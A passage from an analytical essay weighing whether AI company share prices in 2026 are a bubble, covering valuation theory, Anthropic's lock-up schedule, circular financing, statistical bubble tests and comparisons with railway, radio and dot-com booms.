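The evidence is suggestive but limited. No month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railway shares, and each estimate of beta uses only 36 monthly returns. There was also a banking panic in 1857. Pástor and Veronesi reply that share prices began to fall and interest rates began to rise months before the banks failed, but a credit squeeze could also produce that pattern. Pástor and Veronesi chose 1857 partly because share prices behaved as their theory predicted, so the prices are not an independent test of the date.

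### A challenge to the crash mechanism

In March 2026, Gutierrez and Ready reported a more serious problem in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. They reran the original code and found that the crash depended on a simplification. In the main version of the model, the economy has a single chance to adopt the technology, on a fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the outlook from never adopting to adopting now, and the discount rate jumps. If the economy can adopt at any time, good news only brings the expected date a little closer. The discount rate then rises gradually, and share prices climb until adoption.

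The 2009 paper reported that its conclusions held with free timing, but for that case it showed only the ratio of price to book value. That ratio rises and then falls, but the price doesn't fall with it because book value grows faster than the ratio shrinks. Gutierrez and Ready tried 16 combinations of the most important settings with free timing and found no crash. They could produce one only with settings they consider implausible.

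Gutierrez and Ready also looked for the mechanism in real prices. If it caused the dot-com crash, technology shares should have fallen while profits were still improving, but profits fell too. AI companies' share prices and profits rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that if AI shares crash, the spread of AI through the economy is unlikely to be the reason.

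This doesn't affect the earlier argument about uncertainty, which doesn't depend on how a boom ends. But it undermines the comforting idea that a crash in AI shares might simply be a sign of AI's success. The 2004 paper gives a more ordinary explanation for the fall of the Nasdaq. Nasdaq companies' return on book value dropped from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000, enough to cut investors' estimate of the long-run advantage from 3 percentage points to 0.9.

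The theory is also harder to apply to AI because of the size of the companies involved. In the model, uncertainty raises prices when investors can spread the risk, which they can do because the new companies are tiny. The Magnificent Seven are so large that a disappointment about AI would hurt almost everyone who owns American shares. Uncertainty over which lab will win can still support the price of one lab, because an investor can own several, but it can't do much for the price of all of them together.

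### Growth options and present sales

A growth option is the right to expand later if things go well. Suppose a company could spend $100 billion on data centres that will be worth $200 billion if demand is strong and $40 billion if it is weak, with equal probability. If it commits now, its expected gain is $20 billion. If it can wait until demand is known, it builds only in the strong case, and its expected gain is $50 billion. If the two outcomes were instead $240 billion and nothing, committing now would still be worth $20 billion, but the option to wait would be worth $70 billion. Wang and Chen accept that an estimate of fundamental value may miss such options, in which case a price above the estimate does not prove there is a bubble.

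The argument is strongest for a lab whose models could later serve many industries at little extra cost. It is weaker for spending the lab can no longer cancel. Anthropic's long-term compute commitments are mostly obligations rather than options, because the company has promised to pay whether or not demand appears. Pástor and Veronesi assume that trying out a technology costs nothing, and they acknowledge that their model cannot explain the heavy investment that often accompanies technological revolutions.

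Defenders can also point to existing sales. The economist Eric Swanson notes in UC Irvine's *What would the stock market and economy look like without AI?* (2026) that many dot-com companies had no profits. By contrast, Nvidia earned $81.6 billion in revenue in a single quarter of 2026, according to Wang and Chen, and Anthropic already sells tens of billions of dollars of services a year. O'Mahony (2026) reports in *The bigger risk may be an earnings bubble* that profits at American technology companies have grown so fast that their multiples fell while their share prices rose. In mid-October the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, traded at 19.0 times the profits forecast for the next year, according to CEIBS's *AI Bubble*.

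Stocks still look expensive by the CAPE ratio, which divides price by average inflation-adjusted profit over the past ten years. Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) shows that the ratio remained very high in November. A stock can have a high CAPE and a much lower ratio of price to forecast profit if its profits have risen recently. For example, if a company earned $1 a share for nine years and $2 in the tenth, and analysts expect $2.50 next year, a $44 share trades at 17.6 times forecast profit but 40 times its ten-year average. Whether the share is cheap depends on whether the higher profits last.

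John Higgins of the research firm Capital Economics doubts that they will. He thought the bubble in AI share prices had burst by March 2026, and he now worries more about AI companies' earnings (Rogelberg 2026). Lamont has also become uneasy about forecasts. Since 1985, analysts have on average predicted profit growth of 13% a year for the S&P 500, but actual growth has been closer to 7%. By June 2026 they were predicting 20.2%, above the 2000 peak of 18.6% (Lichtenberg 2026). Profits would grow to 2.5 times their current level in five years at 20.2%, compared with 1.4 times at 7%. This is a problem for the view that high prices are a reasonable bet, because investors making a reasonable bet can be unsure but can't be too optimistic on average.

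### What would count against the view

The joint hypothesis problem is especially severe here, because an economist who can also choose how much uncertainty to assume among investors can justify almost any price after the fact. They can explain a rise as good news and a fall as bad news or a higher discount rate. The view is only worth much if its defenders can say what evidence would change their minds.

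In February, Lamont said that the missing sign of a bubble was a rush by companies to sell new shares, which matters because their managers know best when the price is too high. American companies had instead bought back about $1 trillion of their own shares over the previous year. SpaceX and Anthropic then held record IPOs. By June, after wild swings in chip shares, Lamont said that 2026 was starting to look like 1999, although he still would not call it a bubble.

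Defenders of high prices dispute that share sales are a sign of overpricing. Goldman Sachs forecast $225 billion of American IPOs for 2026, far less than companies would spend on buybacks if those continued at the same pace. Companies with expensive data centres to build also need the money, whatever they think of their share price. Pastor and Veronesi argue that high uncertainty encouraged companies to go public in the late 1990s. These replies are reasonable, but they make share sales a much weaker test of overpricing than Lamont first suggested.

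The argument would fail by its own standard if AI shares stopped being volatile while their prices still required great uncertainty about long-run profits. So far they have stayed volatile. Anthropic's shares, for example, lost a third of their opening price and regained it within about two weeks of listing. But a bubble would probably be volatile too, so volatility supports the argument less than calm prices would undermine it.

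In Advisor Perspectives, Fox draws on the Chicago papers to predict that multiples should also shrink as investors learn what AI is worth. The Magnificent Seven's ratios of price to forecast profits had fallen a long way by November, which fits the theory, but doubts about the forecasts would have the same effect. There would be clearer evidence against the view if a lab's shares still sold for 30 times sales after its growth had settled at 20% a year for several years, with little disagreement about its future.

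## The view that prices have outrun what AI companies can earn

In November 2026 Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (the American market regulator) from 2021 to 2025, called AI "already a bubble" and said he expected a downturn to begin before the 2028 presidential election (Wilkins, 2026, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is "Already a Bubble"*). He compares AI to railways, to electricity in the 1920s and to the internet in the 1990s. Each time, investors paid for the infrastructure long before the revenue arrived, and growth eventually stalled and spending shrank. Anadolu Agency's *Former Wall Street regulator warns AI bubble could burst, trigger recession* (2026) names the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio and the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff among those with similar worries.

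Gensler's argument is mostly about spending and debt. Estimates of yearly investment in AI infrastructure reach $800 billion, and he says that large technology companies are spending five times as much as they did three years ago. According to 财联社's *前SEC主席重磅研判：AI确是泡沫，或在2028年大选前破裂并引发衰退* (2026), he thinks lenders have lent too much too quickly, and that some financing arrangements hide how much they could lose. He expects the big technology companies to survive. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reports in *Экс-глава SEC Генслер* (2026) that he expects "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to fail first. He expects a recession like the one after the dot-com crash, milder than the one in 2008.

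He has also said of Anthropic that "they don't have the cash flows yet", in an interview quoted in his newsletter, Power and Consequences (*Newsmax National Report and Bloomberg The Close*, 2026). That isn't literally true, since Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. But at the 3 December price, its existing shares cost about 200 times that amount annualised, so he is right that almost all of the cash needed to justify that price is still to come.

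### Too many winners

The prices look hardest to justify when someone adds up the revenue they require. On Damodaran's ten-year assumptions, Anthropic would need about $1.2 trillion in yearly revenue to justify a $2 trillion price. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI would need about $750 billion to justify its $1.25 trillion target. Together, the two labs would have to sell nearly $2 trillion of services a year, about 17 times their combined rate this autumn. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has promised SpaceX's investors $1 trillion in annual revenue before the end of the decade.

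Any one of these companies might earn enough to justify its price, but they compete for many of the same customers. If the market has room for only one $3 trillion lab, and two labs are equally likely to win, each is worth $1.5 trillion today. Investors who pay $2 trillion for each have overpaid by $1 trillion in total, even though those who backed the winner will profit. Some customers are also resisting the cost. Landymore reports that companies have set tighter spending limits or moved part of their work to cheaper Chinese models, after one reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month.

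Official warnings are more cautious than Gensler's. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that share valuations looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. In November 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, described the world economy as "standing on one leg, on the AI leg", and warned of financial instability if AI faltered. Her warning is about the economy's dependence on AI, which would be a risk even if every share were priced correctly.

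Ed Yardeni, who runs an investment research firm, disagrees with the pessimists. According to 财联社, he says that chip makers trade at a lower multiple of profit than the market as a whole, which was not true of technology shares in 1999. He also thinks that constant worry about a bubble helps keep prices from rising too far. But chip makers' profits rise and fall sharply with demand, so their shares can look cheapest when profits are at their peak, which weakens his first point.

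### How optimists can set the price

The shares can stay expensive even if many people think they are overpriced, partly because refusing to buy a share has little effect on its price. Suppose 100 investors each have enough money for one share in a company. The most pessimistic values it at about $50, the most optimistic at about $150, and the rest are spread evenly in between. If the owners offer only 20 shares, the 20 most optimistic investors buy them at around $130. The average investor, who thinks the share is worth $100, doesn't buy. If the owners later offer 50 shares and nobody has changed their mind, the price must drop to about $100 to attract enough buyers.

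Short sellers can have the same effect, because each borrowed share they sell is another share that someone has to buy. In the example, if they sell 10 borrowed shares on top of the original 20, the price falls to about $120. Wang and Chen trace this argument to work from the 1970s, which showed that optimists set the price when pessimists cannot fully act on their views.

Acting on this view by short selling is expensive. A short seller has to find a lender for the shares, pay a fee and put up collateral, and must add more collateral if the price rises. One who runs out of collateral may have to close the position at a loss, even if the price later falls. Anyone who shorted Anthropic at its November low of $73.85 was down about $45 a share, or 61%, by 3 December.

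Still, many people are making these bets. According to *Short Interest Rose in 14 of 16 AI Stocks in Early November*, by the data firm Equibles, the number of shares borrowed and sold grew for nearly every AI company it tracked, including some whose prices were rising. Investing.com reported the same for Anthropic in *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*. So a shortage of people betting against the stock probably can't explain the price of Nvidia or Alphabet, which have billions of shares in circulation. That explanation is more plausible for a newly listed company, and even more so for OpenAI, which outsiders can hardly short while it remains private.

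Professional investors who think shares are overpriced may also prefer to keep holding them. Imagine that overpriced shares gain 5% in each month that the boom continues and lose 40% in the month it ends. If the chance of the boom ending is 10% a month, a fund manager who stays invested gains an average of 0.5% a month (0.9 × 5% − 0.1 × 40%). Staying invested loses money on average only when the monthly chance exceeds about 11%, and that chance is very hard to estimate. Clients may also withdraw their money from a manager who sells a year too early.

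Funds that borrow to buy shares give optimists more influence over prices as they rise and worsen the losses when they fall. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes in *Big Tech's Big Bets on the Singularity* that in late July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had bet heavily on AI, shrank from $45 billion to about $10 billion in assets within days and had to sell all its listed shares. A hypothetical fund with $3 of shares for every $1 of its clients' money would lose 78% of that money if the shares fell by 26%. Its lenders would demand repayment well before then, and the forced sales would push prices down further.

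### Lock-ups and Anthropic's selling rules

A lock-up is an agreement that stops employees and early investors from selling their shares for some time after an IPO. It keeps the supply of shares small, as in the example with 20 shares. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson (2003) argued in *DotCom Mania* that this helps explain why internet share prices rose so high and then collapsed. They found that investors had difficulty shorting internet companies, so optimists set the price. Then an unprecedented number of lock-ups expired, insiders sold, and the optimists no longer had enough money to hold up the price of all the shares on the market.

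Profits at technology companies were collapsing at about the same time, so it's hard to say how much of the crash the extra shares caused. But investors can check the theory's prediction on known dates, and Anthropic's lock-up is a good opportunity to do so. The table uses figures from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), with about 13.4 billion existing shares.

| Date | Shares that owners may newly sell (maximum) | Total free to trade | Part of existing shares |
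|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 1,127 million | 1,127 million | 8% |
| First trading day | 315 million | 1,442 million | 11% |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | 1,745 million | 13% |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 2,048 million | 15% |
| 19 January | 353 million | 2,401 million | 18% |
| 2 February | 353 million | 2,754 million | 21% |
| After full-year results | 1,700 million | 4,454 million | 33% |

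More releases follow over the next year. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares Anthropic has yet to issue to option holders, employees and noteholders. The 315 million shares released on the first day belonged to current and former staff and to directors other than the founders. The later dates also apply to Class N shares, which have no votes. Anthropic's prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), calls the main holders of these shares "strategic business partners".

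At the 3 December price, the shares due for release on 15 December are worth about $36 billion. Those due after the full-year results are worth about $200 billion, more than twice as much as the whole IPO. In the $130 example, that much extra supply would lower the price considerably unless new buyers appeared.

However, Anthropic published the first of these dates before the sale, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported them a week before the first trade. Investors who know that more shares are coming should offer less now, so the price need not fall on the day those shares arrive. The early evidence is mixed. Anthropic closed at $88.30 on 20 November. Landymore blames insiders who cashed in, but MarketWatch points out that outsiders don't yet know how many of them sold. Within two weeks the shares had passed $118, even though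 staff shares could still be traded, so a larger supply doesn't prevent a rise when demand is strong.

Sales by employees are also weak evidence that they think the price is too high. Someone whose salary and savings both depend on Anthropic has good reason to sell some shares at almost any price. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes how shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker, fell sharply in the six months after its IPO, and employees who had kept theirs lost out.

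### When a supplier pays its own customer

Gensler also objects to circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a company that then buys the supplier's products. The Atlantic's *Something Ominous Is Happening in the AI Economy* suggests that the neocloud CoreWeave may be the purest example. Nvidia invests in CoreWeave, and CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips. The Fab's *Neoclouds and Circular Money* reports that CoreWeave rents those chips to Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft has funded OpenAI, which is also an investor in CoreWeave.

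This can mislead investors. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a cloud company, which spends it all on chips that cost the chip maker $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit. But it has only got its own $10 billion back, so overall it has spent $4 billion and received a stake in the cloud company. If the cloud company finds customers and the stake is worth $10 billion, the chip maker has earned its $6 billion profit. If demand is poor and the stake turns out to be worth $3 billion, the chip maker has in effect lost $1 billion.

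The profit appears in the accounts immediately, while the loss on the stake may appear years later, usually outside operating profit. By then, if shareholders value the chip maker at 20 times profit and expect such sales every year, they will have added $120 billion to its market capitalisation.

Much of this is ordinary business. A car maker may lend a customer the money for a car, and the sale is genuine because the customer repays the loan out of wages. Vendor credit becomes a problem when the customer can repay only with more money from suppliers and investors, because someone outside that circle must eventually pay for the product.

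Microsoft supplied about 60% of CoreWeave's revenue, according to The Fab, which is partly reassuring because Microsoft has large profits from other businesses. OpenAI's position is weaker because its sales cover less than half of its spending, and the rest has to come from investors or existing cash. Anthropic's revenue more than covered its adjusted costs, so its spending on chips and cloud capacity depends less on money from its suppliers, even though several of them own its shares.

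The critic Gary Marcus takes a harsher view of circular financing. Goertzel considers him largely right about its "Ponzi-esque smell" but finds his account too limited. A Ponzi scheme pays early investors with money from later ones and has no real business. AI labs have a real business with tens of billions of dollars in sales, so the comparison fits only the part of their spending that sales don't cover.

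Borrowing can also hide weak demand. Bloomberg's *AI Data Center Boom Sparks Fears of Glut Amid Lending Frenzy* (2025) describes a borrower who wanted a loan for 150% of a data centre's construction cost. On a $1 billion building, the owner could receive $500 million beyond the construction cost before the first tenant arrived. If the borrower defaulted and the building were worth only what it cost, the lender would lose a third of the loan. A January letter to the US Treasury secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), calls many such arrangements "convoluted and opaque". One example is the Hyperion data centre, which Meta is developing through a joint venture with the private lender Blue Owl Capital. A joint venture can carry debt that would otherwise appear in the technology company's accounts, which makes that company look less indebted. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a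 policy paper hosted by Vanderbilt University, recommends that Congress address both circular equity financing and opaque debt.

These practices make reported sales a less reliable guide to demand. Measuring the distortion across the whole industry would require contract terms that the companies mostly keep private.

### What history says about steep rises

Past booms allow a more direct test. Greenwood and colleagues found that just over half of the industries with very steep price rises later crashed, yet the average return across all of them was close to the market's. Both results would hold if, for example, 53% of the industries lost 40% over two years, the other 47% gained about 88%, and the whole market gained 20%. A sceptic who shorts every soaring industry will therefore often be right and still make no money, because the losses on the industries that keep rising are so large.

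They also found that some features of a rise help to separate the booms that crash from those that don't, including how volatile the shares are, how heavily investors trade them, how many new shares companies issue and whether the rise is speeding up. The record IPOs of SpaceX and Anthropic make 2026 look worse on the measure of new shares. This is useful evidence for the bubble case, although 40 episodes over almost a century are too few to say precisely how much the IPOs raise the risk of a crash.

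To apply the result to AI, an analyst must decide which companies form the industry. Nvidia's shares rose about eightfold, from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, while the Nasdaq index roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025. An analyst who counts only chip makers will find a classic warning sign that may not appear when the industry includes every technology company that uses AI.

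### Testing for explosive growth

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, looked at single companies instead. Their test relies on the idea that a bubble feeds on itself, because higher prices attract buyers who push prices higher still. They model each day's price roughly as follows:

today's price = constant + δ × yesterday's price + effect of recent price changes + random shock

The number δ determines what happens to a share price after a surprise. If the price unexpectedly rises by $1 and δ is 1, it stays $1 higher on average, which is how economists expect share prices to behave over short periods. If δ is 0.99, only 37 cents remain after 100 days. If δ is 1.01, the $1 grows to $2.70 over the same 100 days, and the price is called "explosive".

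Sarkar and Wells estimate δ from an initial stretch of daily prices, then re-estimate it as they add each later day. Each time, they multiply (δ − 1) by the number of days and compare the result with a threshold. With 1,000 days of prices, the threshold is about 0.69, so an estimate of δ just above 1.0007 is enough to cross it. To filter out short spikes, they date the start of a bubble only when the result stays above the threshold for at least two months. They use a different threshold to date its end.

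An older version of this test assumes that a share's volatility is constant, and it can mistake a turbulent period for a bubble. For 2022 to 2026 it labelled 11 of 12 leading technology and chip companies as bubbles. The new version allows volatility to change and labelled six: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC (which manufactures most advanced AI chips), Broadcom, Micron and the software company Palantir. These were the main episodes:

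| Company | Explosive growth began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Nvidia | January 2024 | August 2024 |
| TSMC | September 2025 | still continuing in the 2026 data |
| Alphabet | October 2025 | still continuing in the 2026 data |
| Micron | October 2025 | still continuing in the 2026 data |

Nvidia's dates come from the paper's charts, but its discussion of the results gives November 2023 to September 2024. Sarkar and Wells found explosive growth in the Nasdaq as a whole from April 1995 to September 2000, but none between 2020 and 2026. On this evidence, any bubble is in particular companies, mostly chip makers, rather than in technology shares generally.

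The evidence for individual companies is also weaker than the labels suggest. Sarkar and Wells calculated a 95% confidence interval for each company's δ over 2022 to 2026, and only Micron's lay entirely above 1. At that confidence level, Alphabet's and TSMC's prices are still compatible with ordinary behaviour. The test can also miss real bubbles. In simulations, it detected the start of 98% of them in the easiest cases but only about 64% in the hardest. Because it allows for only one bubble per company, finding none in Nvidia's prices after 2024 doesn't show that those prices were sound.

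The test uses prices but not profits, so a price rise that it classifies as explosive can still be fair. If a company's profit rises from $1 to $8 a share in two years and investors always pay 30 times profit, its share price rises from $30 to $240. The test may well classify this as a bubble, although the shares are no more expensive relative to profit than before. Something like this probably happened at Nvidia. Sarkar and Wells note that the episode at Nvidia began after surprisingly good results in November 2023. They take this as support for their dates, but good results are also an ordinary reason for a share price to rise. Nvidia's shares reached $147 in November 2024, after the supposed bubble had ended.

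The dot-com case shows that the date when the test first signals a bubble is a poor guide to value. For the Nasdaq, that date was April 1995. The index was overpriced by 2000, and an investor who sold at the signal would have avoided the crash, but even at its low in October 2002 the index was higher than it had been in April 1995.

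## The view that investors can lose while society gains

Even if AI shares are overpriced and investors lose money on them, the investment may still benefit society. According to Reuters' *There’s no such thing as a ‘good’ bubble* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects some investors to lose "a phenomenal amount of money", and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, expects "gigantic benefits" for society once the market settles. Both men have an interest in the spending continuing, but the idea is much older than their companies' AI plans.

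This view relies on companies keeping little of the value they create, as in the earlier example of the AI tutor, where competition passed most of the benefit to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, according to *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025). Suppose investors put $100 billion into a technology and get back only $50 billion. If that $50 billion is 3.7% of the total benefit, everyone else has gained about $1.3 trillion. Nordhaus's figure is an average over all kinds of innovation, many of which cost far less to build than a data centre, so it shows what is possible and isn't a forecast for AI.

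### How a boom pays for infrastructure

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological change, gave the best-known account of this view in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She identifies five technological revolutions since the late 18th century, which The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) lists as the industrial revolution, steam and railways, steel and heavy engineering, mass production, and information technology. Each begins with an "installation" phase, in which investors pay for far more infrastructure than current demand justifies and come to care more about rising share prices than about profits. A crash follows, and then a "deployment" phase in which people in the rest of the economy learn to use the new infrastructure.

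The crash helps make the infrastructure cheap. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to lay a cable and owes its lenders $100 million a year. Customers pay $40 million a year and the cable costs $10 million a year to run, so the company goes bankrupt. A new owner buys the cable for $200 million and accepts a 10% return, or $20 million a year. It can cut customers' bills by a quarter and still earn that. The lenders have lost $800 million, but the cable works as well as before.

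William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, uses the term "productive bubbles" for booms that fund a technology before anyone can know what it will earn. Companies lay railway tracks or cables, go bust, and leave them to new owners, who may need years of trial and error to find profitable uses. Investors who wanted a reliable forecast first would never have paid for them.

Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber also argue that booms help investors coordinate, in their 2024 book *Boom*, which Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* quotes at length. Suppose a power station and a data centre each earn $10 million if both are built, but either one loses $30 million if built alone. A builder who thinks the other project has less than a 75% chance of going ahead will stay out, so neither may be built. In a boom, each builder is confident that the other will go ahead. Hobart and Huber think this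 works in "inflection" bubbles, where investors expect a future very different from the past. They contrast these with "mean-reversion" bubbles, such as the one in American mortgages in the 2000s, which do more harm.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, applied both books to AI in November 2025. He called the AI boom a bubble and expected it to end with a recession and many bankruptcies, but hoped it would leave behind new power stations, chip factories and inventions. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*, expects large gains for users and thin profits for the companies that sell models, because competition will turn the models into a commodity. Janeway, in the essay that DeLong discusses, is less hopeful about the technology and doubts that large language models can be profitable when businesses must pay people to catch their mistakes.

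Carlota Perez has said that today's boom "is no different" from earlier cycles, according to her website. But she also regards AI as an extension of the information technology revolution, which began in the 1970s and has already had the dot-com crash. This is awkward for admirers such as Thompson, who treats AI as if it were starting a new cycle. If Perez is right that AI belongs to the old cycle, her theory doesn't clearly predict another installation boom, or a golden age after it. She also warns that a society that fails to adapt its institutions risks lasting inequality and stagnation, so she doesn't treat the good outcome as automatic.

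### British railways in the 1840s

Writers on AI often cite the British Railway Mania, whose finances the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko has reconstructed in detail. His *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) reports that Parliament, which had to approve each new line, approved 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Share prices peaked in mid-1845 and fell for about four years, but construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it reached £44 million, more than twice what Britain spent on its military and at least 7% of GDP.

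Railway spending could rise while share prices fell because investors paid for their shares in instalments. The buyer of a £20 share might put down £1 and owe the other £19 whenever the company called for it. Many companies also decided to finish half-built lines and earn a little rather than abandon them and earn nothing.

Investors put about £180 million into railways in the ten years to the end of 1853. They had hoped for dividends of 10% a year, when safe government debt paid about 3%. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) estimates that they received about 2.8% a year from 1849 to 1858. Good, stable companies were expected to yield about 4%. At that yield, a share that pays £10 a year forever is worth £250 and one that pays £2.80 is worth £70, so the shortfall in dividends alone could explain a 72% fall in share prices. The novelist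 Charlotte Brontë owned shares first sold at £50, which rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849. Charles Darwin's main holding, in a larger company, was down by only about 55%. Reuters puts the average fall at 85%.

The railway investors of the 1840s were right about the technology. Traffic kept growing after the crash, as Odlyzko says in Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025), and the network eventually grew to at least 20,000 miles. Enthusiasts had predicted about that size, but they expected it by about 1850, and it took until around 1920. Railway revenue was £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko calculates that investors were in effect counting on £60 million by 1850 or 1852, but revenue in 1852 was £15 million. It reached £109 million by 1905, too late to help someone who had bought in 1845. At a 4% discount rate, a pound of profit that arrives 20 years late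 is worth 46 pence.

Share prices were also a poor guide to which companies would last. Companies built only about half of the 8,000 miles that Parliament approved during the mania. George Hudson, the "railway king", controlled four of Britain's largest railway companies and kept them looking healthy by paying dividends with new investors' money. He also had them buy his own shares above the market price.

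Railway investors in the 1840s had reason to be optimistic, because an earlier railway boom had paid off. In the mid-1830s investors put about £70 million into railways. Share prices soon collapsed, but within a few years the new lines were paying more than government debt. Odlyzko (2010) presents this in *This time is different* as a counterexample to the rule that manias end badly for investors. Forecasters had predicted the revenue of the 1830s lines with remarkable accuracy from existing traffic on roads and canals. The same method failed badly in the 1840s. An AI investor who points to the success of earlier data centres could be making the same mistake as the 1840s investors.

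### Electricity and radio in the 1920s

Electricity and radio spread quickly through the United States in the 1920s. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading radio company, rose more than fivefold between March 1928 and September 1929, although it had never paid a dividend on them, and then lost about 70% in ten weeks. Radio kept spreading after the crash, from about 40% of American households in 1930 to more than 80% in 1940. When Samuel Insull's heavily indebted group of electricity companies collapsed in 1932, investors lost their savings, but the power stations kept running.

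The economic historian Tom Nicholas tested whether investors in this period could recognise good technology. In a 2008 study of American companies from 1910 to 1939, he compared share prices with the patents each company owned. He judged a patent's importance by how often later patents cited it, which investors at the time could not have known. Investors paid more for patents in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and responded to the patents' quality. The 1929 crash did not greatly reduce the value they put on patents relative to factories and equipment.

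This is probably the best evidence that prices in a boom can identify promising companies as well as a promising technology. Those companies still weren't good investments, since high-technology companies didn't earn significantly higher returns than others for most of the 1930s. It is unclear how far the original prices were too high, because the Great Depression cut profits almost everywhere. An investor who correctly forecast the spread of radio could still have lost most of their money by failing to forecast the Depression.

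### The internet and telecom boom

Between 1995 and 2000, listed American telecom companies raised their yearly capital spending from $47 billion to $121 billion. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 300,000 in five years. Traffic was actually doubling roughly once a year, which multiplies it by 32 over the same period. By 2002 only 2.7% of the fibre-optic lines were in use.

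WorldCom and several other telecom companies went bankrupt. The Nasdaq lost nearly 80% of its value and took 15 years to return to its peak. But the fibre-optic cables later carried Netflix and YouTube, and Thompson argues that the web could be so cheap because bankruptcy had written off much of their cost.

The boom also produced inventions that stayed useful after the companies' share prices fell. In 1999 Microsoft, afraid of losing to the browser company Netscape, added a feature to its browser that let part of a web page update without reloading the rest. Programmers later used it to build email and office software that runs in a browser, which weakened Microsoft's hold on computing. This supports Hobart and Huber's argument that a boom speeds up invention by getting many companies to work on related problems at once.

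Investors had again chosen the right technology but expected the money too soon. They also could not have bought shares in some of the eventual winners, such as Google, which remained private until 2004. Odlyzko notes that Yahoo considered search so unimportant that it paid other companies, including Google, to provide it.

Amazon sold shares during the boom, and they later fell by more than 90%, so they had to rise more than tenfold to recover. Someone who bought near the 1999 peak had picked the right technology and one of the most successful companies of the next 25 years, but still had to wait about ten years to break even.

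Pets.com, an online pet supplies retailer, launched its website in 1998, raised $50 million in a round that included Amazon, and shut in November 2000, according to Fast Data Science's *Are we in an AI bubble?* Even Amazon, which knew more than almost anyone about online shopping, backed the wrong retailer. The idea was sound, since Chewy, founded in 2011, built a large business selling pet supplies online once many more people were used to shopping that way. But Pets.com had spent its investors' money on winning customers and selling to them, so its failure left much less for others to use than WorldCom's did. The case for productive bubbles is strongest when the money goes into things other people can reuse.

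### How AI compares

| | Railways, 1840s | Electricity and radio, 1920s | Internet and telecoms, 1995–2002 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples | Brontë's shares: about 24 times dividends at their peak | American market: about 33 times ten-year average profit | American market: about 44 times ten-year average profit | S&P 500: 19 times forecast profit; Anthropic: 23 to 32 times sales |
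| Profits | Good at older lines, none at unbuilt ones | Good at large electrical companies | None at many internet companies | Very high at Nvidia; large losses at OpenAI |
| Source of funds | Individual shareholders | Shares, often bought with loans; company debt | Mostly shares for internet companies, much debt for telecoms | Profits from other businesses, new shares, growing debt |
| Life of main assets | Decades | Decades | Decades for fibre | Years for chips, decades for buildings and power |
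| Concentration | Many regional companies | A few manufacturers and utility groups | Many new companies | A few very large companies |

The multiples are calculated differently, so the S&P 500's multiple of 19 doesn't show that shares are cheaper than in 1929 or 2000. American shares still looked very expensive this autumn on the CAPE ratio, which uses ten years of earnings.

The clearest difference in AI's favour is that the largest AI companies have profitable businesses that could absorb a great deal of wasted spending. A railway investor in 1845 often paid for a line that did not exist, and many dot-com companies had few customers. Demand also looks stronger than it did for fibre, since the hyperscalers have said they cannot supply as much computing power as customers want.

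The concentration of market value in a few companies has mixed effects. Sarkar and Wells list 12 leading technology and chip companies that were together worth about $25 trillion in March 2026. A company of that size can survive a bad investment that would have bankrupted a Victorian railway. But according to Roberts's *AI and the railway mania*, the ten largest American companies make up over 40% of the S&P 500's value, so people who never chose to invest in AI could lose money through their pensions.

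The short life of AI chips is the strongest reason to doubt that this view applies to AI. Investors' losses can benefit society later only if the assets they paid for still work when demand arrives. If demand takes ten years to catch up, railway track or cable that lasts 30 years still has two-thirds of its life left, but a chip that companies write off over about five years will have worn out or become too inefficient to be worth running. Britain's railway network took decades longer than investors expected to reach its full size, and AI chips would be useless well before the end of a delay like that.

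If chips wear out quickly, a glut of them can't last as long as the glut of fibre did. This is some compensation, but mainly for the surviving sellers, because users gain from a glut while it lasts.

Thompson accepts that spending on chips may leave little behind, but hopes that the rest of the spending will leave more. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, has said that its data centre sites will last 15 to 20 years, and Amazon added 3.8 gigawatts of capacity in one year. Power stations are useful even if nobody wants more AI. Better training methods may also last, as the web programming techniques of the 1990s did. How much a crash would leave for others therefore depends on the share of spending that goes on chips, which is large.

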